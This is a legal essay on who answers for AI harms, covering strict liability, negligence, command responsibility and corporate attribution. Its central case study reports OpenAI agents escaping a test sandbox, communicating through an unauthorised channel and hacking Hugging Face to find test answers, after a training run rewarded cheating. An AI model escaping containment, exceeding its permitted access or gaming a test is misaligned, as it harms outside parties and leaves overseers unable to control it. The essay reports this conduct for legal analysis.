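# Liability for AI harms: answering for the act and answering for the failure to prevent it

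## What separates liability for an AI's act from liability for failing to prevent it?

Liability for AI harms is the legal rules that determine who must answer when an AI system injures a person, damages property or breaks into a computer. An AI system has no legal personality, owns nothing with which to pay a victim and cannot be convicted, so someone else must answer for the harm. This is usually the company that trains the model (the developer) or the company that puts it to use (the deployer), and one company is often both. Liability is harder to assign to developers, because a developer may not have told its system to do the harmful thing or known that it could.

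A developer can be liable for harm caused by an AI system on two grounds. Act-based liability follows from what the system did, however careful the developer was. Duty-based liability follows from the developer's failure to train, monitor or correct the system as it should have. Dog-bite laws use both approaches. In many American states a dog's owner is liable for a bite even if she was careful, while in others the victim must show that the owner knew the dog was dangerous or was careless with it.

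For AI, the choice between the two kinds of liability affects what a developer gains from alignment work, meaning the research, training, testing, monitoring and correction that aim to make AI systems act as their developers and the law intend. A developer that must pay for every harm gains from this work only as far as it prevents harm, whereas one that must pay only for its lapses gains when a court or regulator accepts the work as the care it owed. The main practical question about the two approaches is which gives developers the better reason to do alignment work.

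### The basic legal terms

Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of fault. Someone who keeps a tiger is liable if it mauls a person, even if the cage was well built. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) includes keeping wild animals and storing explosives in a populated area among its standard examples of activities that American courts class as abnormally dangerous.

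Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. A driver is negligent if she hits a cyclist while reading her phone, but not if she was watching the road and could not have avoided a cyclist who swerved in front of her. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that negligence covers a vast range of risky activities by default. Everyone owes reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk of injury or property damage, so AI developers already owe it without any new statute.

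Vicarious liability makes one party answer for a wrong that another commits while acting for it. If a courier on her rounds carelessly drives into a parked car, her employer pays for the damage, even if it trained and supervised her well. But the employer is vicariously liable only if the courier committed a wrong. The doctrine therefore fits AI awkwardly, because a machine cannot commit a legal wrong unless the law treats its conduct as a person's.

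All of these belong mainly to civil law, in which one party sues another. In criminal law, the state prosecutes. A drunk driver who injures a pedestrian may face both a civil claim for the pedestrian's medical bills and a prosecution for the offence. A criminal conviction requires stronger proof and, for serious crimes, usually a guilty state of mind. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, argues that damages merely move money between two parties, whereas a conviction publicly condemns the conduct and can place a company's safety programme under court supervision. This slightly overstates the contrast, since governments also bring civil suits and civil courts can order companies to change their practices.

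### Three choices inside a liability rule

Arguments about AI liability often confuse three choices that a legislature can make separately. The first is whether harm must occur before anyone is liable. In a town with a leash law, a warden can fine the owner of a loose dog even if it has bitten nobody, but a postman has no claim against the owner until the dog bites him. The second is whether taking good care excuses the defendant. The third is who must prove that the defendant took care or failed to. The burden of proof can decide a case against an AI developer, because the developer holds the test results, logs and internal messages that would show whether it took care.

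| Rule | Must harm occur first? | Does good care excuse? | Who must prove care, or its absence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Yes | No | Nobody |
| Vicarious liability | Yes, through a wrong by the employee | No; the employer's own care is irrelevant | Nobody, as regards the employer |
| Negligence | Yes | Yes | Normally the victim |
| Failure-to-prevent offence | Yes, in the form of a listed offence | Yes | The company |
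| Safety duty enforceable without harm | No | Usually | Usually the regulator or prosecutor |

A company commits a failure-to-prevent offence when someone acting for it commits a listed offence, such as bribery or fraud, and the company cannot show that it had adequate or reasonable procedures to prevent it. Liability depends on the listed offence rather than on harm, since a bribe may leave no identifiable victim.

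Strict and vicarious liability are act-based, at least from the standpoint of the company that pays, while the safety duty is purely duty-based. Negligence and failure-to-prevent offences combine the two approaches because they require both a harm and a lapse. Neither applies to a careful developer whose system does damage, or to a careless one whose system happens to do none. Slabe's proposed AI offence has the same two-part structure, with the system's conduct supplying the act and the company's precautions determining fault.

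The burden of proof can also make a rule work differently from what its label suggests. If a statute excuses careful developers but makes them prove their care, and no expert can say with confidence what adequate training of a given model would have been, few developers could meet the burden. The rule would then work much like strict liability. Strict liability can itself be weaker than it sounds, because the victim must still connect the developer's system to the loss. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses AI to help steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose system it was.

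### Acts and omissions

Courts have long treated a failure to act more leniently than an act, which complicates duty-based liability. In England and most of the United States, a passer-by who watches a stranger drown, when she could have pulled him out at no risk to herself, has broken no law. France and Germany make it a crime to withhold help in such a case. The usual defence of the lenient rule is that it protects liberty. A duty not to push people into rivers leaves a person free to do almost anything else, while a duty to rescue can require her to act at any moment. A duty to rescue also raises a practical problem, since a court would struggle to say which of fifty people on the bank should pay. And the bystander, unlike the person who pushes, leaves the victim no worse off than if she had stayed at home.

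The law's leniency toward failures to prevent harm ends when the defendant already had some tie to the victim or the danger. A parent must rescue her child, and a prison must take care to hold its dangerous inmates. Someone who knocks a swimmer into deep water, even by accident, must try to help.

A developer that failed to stop its AI system resembles someone who failed to control a third party, except that the developer also built the system. It chose the data and rewards that shaped the system, and if it runs the system itself, it also chooses the safeguards and can turn the system off. Slabe illustrates this with Daedalus, who gave his son Icarus wings of feathers and wax, knowing that heat melts wax. A driver who does not brake has also omitted something, but no court would treat her as a bystander, because not braking is a careless way of driving. In the same way, someone who runs a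 model without monitoring it is running it carelessly.

If a court classifies the developer's behavior as only an omission, the victim must first establish that the developer had some special duty to act. If the court classifies it as careless conduct, the general duty of reasonable care already applies, and the question is what reasonable care required.

This reasoning has limits. Developers train models instead of writing their behaviour line by line, so a company can build a system without knowing everything it will do. That ignorance is a good defence against a charge of intending the harm but a poor one against a charge of creating the risk. The developer's distance from the model's use matters more. Once a model is in other hands, the deployer and the user also shape its behaviour, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts typically decline to impose strict liability on the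 maker of a dangerous object after the object has left the maker's control. The developer's defence is weakest when it was running the system itself.

### The Hugging Face incident

That was OpenAI's position in July 2026, when agents powered by its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Agents are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had trained the models and was running them internally to test their hacking ability. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had reduced the usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do. It intended the agents to stay inside an isolated environment, but they got out, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers.

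Hugging Face had disclosed the breach five days earlier, before it knew whose models were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models on the platform. The company also informed law enforcement. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the material accessed included five customer datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into the environment of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and an account on another service. The known losses are exposed data and the labour of investigating, rebuilding systems and replacing credentials.

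*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a fuller account that OpenAI published on 26 August, calls the episode a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". It also contains most of the evidence a critic would need to accuse the company of carelessness. In late May, an internal team noticed unauthorised communication between agents and forbidden internet access. Axios reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July a security team dealt with a related fault and the evaluations resumed, although the leaders of that response did not understand the significance of what colleagues had seen in May. The company's failure may also have been more than an omission, because OpenAI found that one training run behind the main model had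 reinforced increasingly elaborate forms of cheating, which may have contributed to what the agents did in July.

Two AI safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated separately. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel and that roughly 700 attacked Hugging Face directly. These counts cover 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as in scope (Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The warnings of May and June came earlier, so the public evidence about them comes largely from OpenAI.

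Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI, and the two companies worked together on the investigation and repairs. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the agents' records for researchers to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. OpenAI had committed to neither when The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. Slabe, an outsider, infers that Hugging Face had commercial reasons to cooperate rather than sue, since a smaller company depends on good relations with the rest of the industry. He allows that a company in this position may recover its losses privately.

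On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Its central claim, quoted by Lotz (2026) in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, is close to pure act-based liability: "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents." Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that LASST relies on California's anti-hacking statute and wants no damages, only a court order against further unauthorised access. LASST also invokes a California law that prevents a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm on its own. But it also alleges that OpenAI's staff caused the intrusion knowingly or in wilful blindness, and it objects to the decision to disable safeguards. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

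California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November, and his case is mainly duty-based. He alleges that OpenAI developed and tested its models "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (AFP, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also accuses the company of deceiving the public about safety. OpenAI told his investigators, according to the complaint, that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in tests; it had made only 27 of those cases public. The state is seeking court orders, the surrender of profits and, Xinhua reports, civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). In a negligence case, that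 reply could help OpenAI because common practice in an industry is some evidence of reasonable care, but it could also hurt the company because a danger that every laboratory has identified is hard to describe as unforeseeable.

Under act-based liability, a court would ask whether OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, what loss resulted, and whether the law attributes the agents' conduct to OpenAI. It would not need to consider the alert of 27 June, or a dispute The Next Web describes over whether the models escaped on their own or engineers had set up the test environment badly.

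Under duty-based liability, that dispute and that alert become central. The court would ask what a careful developer would have done with the warnings OpenAI had, and whether that would have prevented the intrusion. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The legal literature offers some support for that claim. Two years earlier, van der Merwe and colleagues had imagined a company whose researchers, while assessing a model's capabilities, prompt it to write a computer worm that then escapes the test environment. They thought the company could be liable in negligence. The parallel is imperfect because nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack an outside company. There is also little case law on how careful a developer must be, as Eastland (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone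 Rogue*. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that the publicity this incident received will make it harder for the next developer to claim surprise.

Strict liability and negligence both require harm. If Hugging Face's defences had kept the agents out and it had suffered no loss, it would have had no claim for damages under either. OpenAI's staff would still have let the evaluation run on after the alert of 27 June, but only a safety duty enforceable without harm would have made the company answer for that decision.

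## What does superior responsibility require, and can it reach an AI developer?

Superior responsibility, also called command responsibility, makes a military commander or civilian superior criminally responsible for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. International courts have used it mostly against the leaders of armies, militias and prison camps. It is relevant to AI because it covers a person who neither committed nor ordered a crime but had power over those who did. A developer is in a similar position when its system does damage that nobody at the company wanted. Some legal scholars have proposed extending the doctrine to AI systems, though they disagree about whether it could apply to developers or only to the soldiers who use AI weapons.

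### From Yamashita to the Rome Statute

The modern doctrine began with the trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japan's forces in the Philippines at the end of the Second World War. Troops under his command killed tens of thousands of civilians. An American military commission tried him in late 1945 for failing to control his men, not for ordering the killings. Yamashita answered that he had not known about the killings and that American attacks had wrecked his communications. The commission sentenced him to death, and in February 1946 the US Supreme Court refused to intervene, by six votes to two. The majority held that a commander must take the measures within his power that are appropriate in the circumstances to protect prisoners and civilians.

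Justice Frank Murphy objected in dissent that the charge did not allege that Yamashita knew of the crimes, and that the United States was blaming him for a loss of control that its own forces had worked to bring about. The commission never made clear whether it convicted him because he must have known, because he should have known, or simply because he was in command. The last ground would come close to strict liability. Later courts and treaties moved away from that by defining the knowledge and the failure to act required to hold a superior liable.

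The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) gave the doctrine its present form in 1998, in a case about Čelebići, a prison camp in Bosnia. *Command Responsibility at the ICTY* (Van Sliedregt, 2011) describes the judgment as the first extensively reasoned ruling on the subject by an international tribunal since Nuremberg and Tokyo. The judges convicted a guard and a deputy commander for crimes they had personally committed against detainees, and Zdravko Mucić, the camp's de facto commander, for the crimes of his subordinates.

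The judges required proof of three things. The accused must have been the superior of the person who committed the crime. He must have known, or had reason to know, that the subordinate was about to commit it or had done so. And he must have failed to do what was necessary and reasonable to stop the crime or, once it had happened, to punish the perpetrator. In 2006 the judges in another case, *Orić*, added that a subordinate must actually have committed a crime. Earlier courts had thought this too obvious to mention, but it is the most troublesome requirement for AI.

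Article 28 of the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* (ICC), the 1998 treaty that governs the court, keeps the same structure with two changes. It sets different mental standards for military and civilian superiors, and it covers only crimes that subordinates commit "as a result of" the superior's failure to exercise proper control.

### Control, knowledge and measures

A superior must have had effective control, which the courts define as the material ability to prevent or punish the crime. A man with no formal appointment can have effective control, as Mucić did, and a general can lack it. Influence alone is not enough, according to a ruling in the Case Matrix Network, an online library of international criminal law. Sefer Halilović, a Bosnian Muslim commander, stood trial for the 1993 murders of 62 Bosnian Croats. The judges acquitted him because they were not convinced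 that he had effective control over the troops at the time, as IWPR's *Command Responsibility Convictions* reports.

The mental standard varies with the court and the kind of superior. The difference is clearest for a superior who never asked what his subordinates were doing and received no warning.

| Rule | What the superior must have known | Is a superior who never asked, and had no warning, liable? |
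|---|---|---|
| ICTY, all superiors | Knew, or had information that put him on notice | No |
| Article 28, military commanders | Knew, or should have known in the circumstances | Yes, if a reasonable commander would have found out |
| Article 28, civilian superiors | Knew, or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes | No |

The usual reason for the stricter military rule is that commanders direct armed people under discipline, and have courts martial and a reporting chain that a minister or factory director lacks. For civilians, Article 28 also requires that the crimes concerned activities within the superior's effective responsibility and control, which would normally exclude what an employee does on a weekend off.

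The duties to prevent and to punish are separate. A commander who learns of a planned massacre and lets it happen cannot make up for this by punishing the killers later, according to another ruling that the Case Matrix Network reproduces. A commander who could not have foreseen a massacre still becomes liable if he learns of it afterwards and suppresses the report.

The causation clause fits the duty to prevent better than the duty to punish, since a failure to punish cannot cause a crime that is already over. The ICTY did not require causation. In the ICC's case against the Congolese militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba, some judges looked for a high probability that proper action would have prevented the crimes, while others thought that no causal link was necessary. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, would infer the link from the superior's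 failure to act when he had the power to do so. This approach is simple to apply, but it gives the clause almost no effect. Under it, a court would also convict a negligent superior whose intervention would have come too late.

### The Bemba appeal and the danger of hindsight

The *Bemba* case was largely about the meaning of "necessary and reasonable measures". In 2002 Bemba sent troops into the neighbouring Central African Republic to support its president against a rebellion, and some of them murdered, raped and pillaged. Trial judges convicted him in 2016 and sentenced him to eighteen years in prison. Two years later the appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two.

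Bemba had set up inquiries, written to the United Nations' representative in the country and eventually withdrawn his troops. The trial judges found these steps inadequate and listed others he could have taken. The majority in the ICC (2018) appeal judgment held that such a list proves little, because a court that knows crimes occurred can nearly always think of something that might have stopped them. The majority saw "a very real risk" of judging commanders with hindsight.

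The majority wrote that Article 28 "is not a form of strict liability". A commander may weigh the benefits and drawbacks of different measures, and may choose the least disruptive one if he can reasonably expect it to work. The court must identify specific measures that were available at the time and that a reasonably diligent commander in a comparable position would have taken, and the accused does not have to show that what he did was enough.

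The majority then found several errors in the conviction. The trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulty of investigating soldiers remotely in a foreign country, and had ignored evidence that Bemba asked that country's prime minister for an international inquiry. They had blamed him for the poor results of his own inquiries without checking whether the flaws were serious, whether he knew of them, and whether he had the ability and authority to correct them. They had also counted his wish to protect his militia's reputation against the measures he took, although measures taken for that reason can still work.

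The remedies also did not match the crimes. The majority observed that measures that fail to stop five hundred crimes may still be adequate for the twenty that the prosecution has proved. Finally, the trial judges had faulted Bemba for not moving his troops away from civilians, which the prosecution had not listed in advance among the measures he should have taken. He said that with proper notice, he would have argued that moving them risked deaths from friendly fire.

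The acquittal remains controversial. In their dissent (ICC, 2018), Judges Monageng and Hofmański rejected both the majority's way of reviewing factual findings and its conclusions about reasonable measures. A contributor to the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* argues that the words "all" and "necessary" call for high expectations, and that the majority "placed the bar quite low". Amnesty International's *Making sense of command responsibility* doubts that motive had affected the trial judges' whole assessment, and adds that a commander's motives can be relevant. These criticisms mainly concern how strictly to judge Bemba, and do not weaken the warning against hindsight. That warning applies at least as strongly to AI, because an investigator with the full logs of a failure can easily pick out the one line that pointed to it beforehand.

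### Guilty of the crime, or of neglect?

Courts and scholars have never agreed on what a convicted superior is guilty of. On one view, superior responsibility is a mode of liability, a way of taking part in someone else's crime. Meloni (2007) notes that in international criminal law an accomplice is convicted of the same crime as the perpetrator, so a negligent commander could be convicted of murder or even genocide. On the other view, the subordinates' crime triggers the superior's liability, but the superior is guilty only of a separate offence of neglecting a duty.

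The judges who acquitted Halilović gave the fullest statement of the separate-offence view. They reasoned that international law imposes a duty on superiors to prevent and punish crimes, and that a superior is culpable for failing in that duty. He does not share the responsibility of the people who committed the crimes. But the gravity of those crimes affects his responsibility, so failing to stop a massacre is worse than failing to stop a theft. Buchan and Tsagourias prefer this view because each person then answers for his own fault.

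Critics reply that the text of Article 28 supports the opposite view. It makes a commander responsible "for crimes" that his forces commit, and the trial judges in *Bemba* read it as a mode of liability. Darryl Robinson, a Canadian legal scholar, argued in 2012 that the ICTY had created its own difficulty by deciding early on that a superior's neglect need not contribute to the crime. Its judges then struggled to justify convicting someone of a crime to which he had contributed nothing, and some avoided the problem by declaring him guilty of something else. Robinson would again require a causal contribution. Van Sliedregt finds traits of both views in the doctrine and no consistent answer in the tribunal's rulings.

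Whether a superior is held liable for taking part in his subordinates' crimes or for his own neglect can decide a case. Amir Kubura took command of a Bosnian army brigade in April, and prosecutors charged him with failing to punish crimes that its soldiers had committed in January. He could not be guilty of taking part in those crimes, because he had no power over the soldiers when they acted. But if superiors answer for their own neglect, his failure to punish the soldiers after he took command could be enough. The ICTY's appeal judges ruled in his favour in 2003, over two strong dissents. An AI company faces a similar question when it buys a smaller firm and learns that one of the firm's models has already done damage.

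Germany's Code of Crimes against International Law, in force since 2002, splits superior responsibility into three parts. A superior who knowingly lets a subordinate commit a crime receives the same punishment as the perpetrator. One who neglects to supervise commits a separate offence, with a maximum of five years in prison if the neglect was deliberate and three if it was careless. Failing to report a subordinate's crime is another offence. This matches the punishment to the fault, so a careless officer is not labelled a war criminal. But even the supervision offence applies only if a subordinate committed a crime that the superior could have foreseen and prevented.

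The dispute is over whether a superior is guilty as a participant in what others did or for his own failure to supervise them. It closely resembles the choice between act-based and duty-based liability for AI. On either view, the prosecution must prove both a subordinate's crime and the superior's lapse. Superior responsibility therefore belongs with negligence and failure-to-prevent offences, which combine the two approaches.

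### Can a machine commit the underlying crime?

Nearly every serious crime requires a guilty mind, such as an intention to kill. In *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, Coco (2026) considers a general who sends an autonomous weapon into a city knowing that it has mistaken civilians for fighters before. The weapon destroys a school. Coco doubts that superior responsibility would apply in the usual way even here, because the weapon is a tool that cannot form a criminal intent, so no subordinate has committed a crime. If a human subordinate misuses an AI system, however, that person can commit a crime and the superior can answer for failing to stop it.

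Buchan and Tsagourias propose two solutions to the problem. The first is that a weapon can "know" things as the Rome Statute defines knowledge, which is awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will follow in the ordinary course of events. The ICC requires virtual certainty about consequences, and they argue that a weapon programmed to destroy the target it attacks can have that certainty. The second, which they prefer, is to treat a wrongful act as sufficient, whatever the perpetrator's state of mind. A mentally impaired soldier who shoots civilians may have an excuse, but his commander should still have stopped him. The duty to intervene also arises before anyone can find out what the perpetrator was thinking.

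This argument is persuasive for conduct that is wrong on its face, but the conduct behind a war crime often is not. The crime of attacking civilians requires intent, so a pilot who bombs a school after an honest and reasonable mistake may have committed no crime. Without the mental element, a court could not distinguish an autonomous weapon's crimes from its accidents. Other offences would be easier to apply to AI. A court need not decide what software intended to establish that it entered a computer without permission.

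Coco suggests that the separate-offence view might also help. If superior responsibility became a general duty to take feasible measures against certain harms, it could apply where AI was involved, though he warns that this would need significant legal development. For example, the German code already makes failure of supervision a separate offence, but that offence still depends on a subordinate's crime. To cover AI, a legislature would have to require a defined harmful event instead.

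### Who controls the system, and for how long?

Buchan and Tsagourias argue that an autonomous cyber weapon can count as a subordinate because it works within a system of command, where a commander can give it orders, monitor it, correct it and withdraw it. Coco answers that control over a weapon differs in kind from control over people. A developer can change a model's dispositions overnight, which no officer can do to a soldier. But the developer's control is also less secure, because a model's training may fail to carry over to a situation the developer never tested, whereas a soldier can understand why an order is unlawful and refuse it.

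A developer may also lose control of its model. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch it, restrict it and switch it off. One that publishes the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can do none of this to the copies that others download. Buchan and Tsagourias cite an ICC decision that a superior must have had effective control at least when the crimes were about to happen. Under that rule, a developer that released a dangerous model would escape liability by giving up the power to correct it. They reply that a reasonable commander would not deploy a weapon before testing it or in a setting where she cannot control it. By the same reasoning, a developer's fault would lie in its decision to release the model, but a statute would have to say so, because the existing rule requires control when the crimes are about to happen.

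Another gap appears when a system pursues its own goal outside the commander's instructions. Buchan and Tsagourias conclude that the commander then lacks effective control, so command responsibility cannot arise. Yet preventing this kind of failure is one of the main aims of alignment work. On their view, the less control a superior had over the system, the safer he would be from prosecution, even if he had lost control through carelessness. Courts could avoid this result by considering whether he could still shut the system down in practice.

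Buchan and Tsagourias aim their proposal at military users and expressly exclude manufacturers, developers and the officials who approve weapons for military use. They would include a programmer only in exceptional circumstances, such as when the programmer decides how a weapon will behave in set scenarios and the commander relies on that programming without question.

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, go much further. They call AI systems "digital subordinates" and would treat developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders in fact, alongside battlefield officers. Their main example is Lavender, an Israeli military system that scores how likely people in Gaza are to have links to militant groups. They cite reports that analysts often spent only twenty seconds on each target. They argue that in such conditions, the people who choose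 the training data and the threshold for flagging someone take part in the targeting decision.

Scharf and Bazzy are right about designers' influence, but the law also requires the power to prevent or punish the act. An engineer who sets a threshold and then hands over the software usually cannot stop a particular strike or discipline anyone for it. Calling that engineer a commander would drop the requirement that made it fair to hold commanders responsible. Scharf and Bazzy's claim is stronger for a developer that keeps operating and updating the system while it is in use.

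They also propose to treat people who knowingly contribute to an AI system's crimes as accessories. Coco agrees that aiding and abetting can reach a developer far from the battlefield, but only if there is a crime to assist. A developer whose tool helps human officials persecute a minority could therefore be liable. If a fully autonomous system caused the harm alone, the guilty mind would again be missing.

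### Knowledge, and the temptation not to look

Chris Jenks, a law professor writing in 2022 for the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, treats foreseeability as the test of a commander's responsibility. He imagines a crewed aircraft and an AI-enabled one that each mistake a school for an enemy command post. A commander who knows of the mistakes and sends both aircraft out again can be criminally liable for what follows in either case. But if nobody could reasonably have foreseen the first mistake, nobody is criminally liable for it. Jenks points out that the law treats human error the same way.

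Developers may be better placed than commanders to foresee such mistakes. Jenks observes that a weapon's tolerance for risk is built in before the weapon reaches the officer who uses it. He therefore raises the possibility, which he credits to the legal scholar Geoff Corn, of holding people who test and evaluate AI weapons criminally liable if they knew or should have known of a danger and failed to limit it. This would extend liability further back than Buchan and Tsagourias would, without treating testers as commanders.

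Buchan and Tsagourias set a demanding standard for what a commander should know. She cannot plead a lack of technical expertise, and she must question the system's output. An error in a training exercise, a technical report of a defect or a warning from a security company can put her on notice. But she need not predict every action of a system that learns, and she has a defence if her assessment was reasonable but turned out to be wrong. A similar standard for developers would give them a reason to investigate near misses, since an ignored near miss would be evidence against them.

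But the executives of an AI company are civilians, and Article 28 makes civilian superiors liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded clear information about them. This rule can discourage testing. An executive who commissions a thorough evaluation may receive a clear warning and become liable for ignoring it, while one who commissions nothing has no warning to disregard. Scharf and Bazzy claim that accessory liability would remove the advantage of ignorance, but it is hard to see how, because the liability they propose requires a knowing contribution. The "should have known" standard deals with the problem more directly, because it treats a failure to look as a fault in itself.

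### From punishment to remediation

A court martial can imprison a soldier, which may deter others, but it cannot imprison an AI system. Scharf and Bazzy respond by directing discipline at the humans responsible for the system. Buchan and Tsagourias rely instead on Article 28's reference to measures to "repress" crimes. The trial judges in *Bemba* interpreted that word to mean, among other things, to restrain or hold back, and a commander can restrain a machine. If a design flaw causes a crime, she must have the flaw patched or send the system back for reprogramming. If neither is possible at once, she must withdraw the system until it is safe to use again.

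For a developer, this becomes a duty to investigate what went wrong, correct or withdraw the model, and report the matter to the authorities. The duty would apply even if the developer could not have foreseen the first failure. A company whose careful testing missed a fault would be blameless for the initial damage but liable if it left the fault in place. Because copies of a model share their flaws, failing to correct a flaw can have wider effects than failing to punish one soldier.

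The appeal judges' reasoning in *Bemba* would protect developers from some unfair accusations about either duty. A prosecutor could not simply list the known safety techniques that the company had not used. She would have to name a particular test, restriction or shutdown, and show that a diligent developer would have chosen it given the information available at the time. The company could answer that the measure was too burdensome for the likely benefit, or that a less disruptive one seemed likely to work. It would not have to prove that its alignment work was sufficient, but it would still need records of what it knew and why it chose as it did, since these would be the best evidence that a decision was reasonable when it was made.

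### OpenAI's agents under the same tests

Article 28 could not apply to the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face's systems. The ICC tries genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, not ordinary hacking. It also could not try a company, because Article 25, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, limits its jurisdiction to natural persons. A legislature could still borrow Article 28's elements for a domestic offence, and the incident helps show how they would work.

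Control would be the easiest element to prove, because OpenAI was running its own models in its own evaluation and could have stopped them. Identifying an individual superior would be harder, because the staff on call, the security team and the executives shared the power to stop an evaluation. The models' lack of a guilty mind would defeat the case if the offence required them to have committed a full crime, but not if their unauthorised entry were enough.

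The military and civilian standards of knowledge could lead to opposite results. The warnings of May and June gave a careful superior good reason to ask questions, so under the military standard a prosecutor could plausibly argue that a superior should have known an attack on outside systems was possible. Under the civilian standard, the prosecutor would have to show that one particular person had clear information that the attack was about to happen and consciously disregarded it. On the public evidence, different teams had different parts of the information, which would probably protect each of their leaders, although evidence of the wilful blindness alleged in one of the lawsuits could change the result.

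The prosecutor would also have to identify a measure that OpenAI could have taken. An obvious one is halting the evaluation after the June alert, which would have been far easier than moving troops in a war. OpenAI could reply that the reduced safeguards served a legitimate test, and that the alert looked less serious at the time than it does now. It would have a harder time defending the decision to resume the evaluations in early July. By then the company had found misconduct by its agents, and the duty to correct the system would have applied before the attack on Hugging Face began. The later investigation and repairs could count as remediation, but they could not excuse an earlier failure to prevent the attack.

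## Can an AI's conduct count as the company's own?

Superior responsibility treats the superior and the wrongdoer as separate people. Company law often treats a company and whoever acts for it as one, because a company can act only through others. If a court counted an AI system's conduct as its developer's own, the developer could be liable for the act itself, and a victim would not have to trace the harm to a particular employee's mistake. But the existing rules assume that whoever acts for a company is human.

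### How a company acts in law

In the United States the main rule is respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". This form of vicarious liability makes a courier's employer pay for a car the courier damages, and federal courts have also used it to convict companies of crimes since a Supreme Court decision in 1909. Mihailis Diamantis explains in *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021) that under this rule both the acts and the thoughts of employees count as the company's. The employee must be acting within the scope of the job and intend, at least partly, to benefit the company, but courts interpret both conditions broadly. An employee who disobeys orders can still be acting within the scope of the job, and the intended benefit may be minor or never arrive.

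English employers are vicariously liable in tort much as American ones are, but English criminal law is narrower. To convict a company of most offences that require a guilty mind, prosecutors traditionally had to prove the guilt of someone senior enough to be its "directing mind and will". In 1971 the House of Lords cleared Tesco of charging more for washing powder than its poster advertised. The branch manager had failed to check the shelves, but he was too junior for his failure to count as Tesco's own, so the company could blame him as a separate person.

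That rule favoured large companies, whose directors rarely handle the transactions that go wrong. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 widened it for economic crimes such as fraud and bribery. A company now commits the offence if a senior manager commits it while acting within their actual or apparent authority. That includes anyone with a significant role in running a substantial part of the business, so a regional head with no seat on the board can qualify. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, extends this rule to all offences.

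### Why both rules stall on software

A 1999 memorandum from the US Justice Department, which Diamantis quotes, states that a corporation "can only act through natural persons". The English statute likewise requires an individual. Both rules are easy to apply when a person uses software to do wrong. For example, retailers on Amazon's marketplace agreed to fix the price of posters and programmed their pricing algorithms accordingly. The Justice Department charged executives, because the algorithms only carried out an agreement that people had made.

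When nobody planned the harm, there may be no human wrong to attribute to the company. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber and later charged the safety driver. According to a 2019 article on Oxford Law Blogs, such inquiries end early because an algorithm is not an employee and has no independent mental state, so respondeat superior cannot apply, even if the company looks as purposeful from the outside as one that uses people.

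A company may also escape liability when work is divided among many people, because respondeat superior attributes the misconduct of single employees, and each of them may be innocent. One federal appeals court responded with a "collective knowledge" doctrine, which adds together what different employees knew, but few other courts have adopted it. The doctrine could matter to OpenAI, whose teams held different parts of the warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. It would help a prosecutor prove what the company knew, but it would not attribute the AI agents' conduct to the company.

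### Treating software as an employee

Diamantis would change the rule about acts so that an algorithm's conduct counts as a company's own if the company has substantial control over the algorithm and claims substantial benefits from it. Evidence of control includes designing, monitoring and modifying the system, and being able to override it or shut it down. A company that meets both conditions can prevent the harm because it controls the algorithm, and can fairly bear the cost because it benefits.

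Uber met both conditions, on his analysis. A harder case is the robot that killed Wanda Holbrook at a Michigan car-parts plant in 2015. Her employer benefited from the robot but apparently had not designed it and may have been unable to override it. Another company that designed the robot and could override it might be the right defendant. *Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022) uses the same two conditions to decide when a company should be liable for an algorithm as if it were a human employee.

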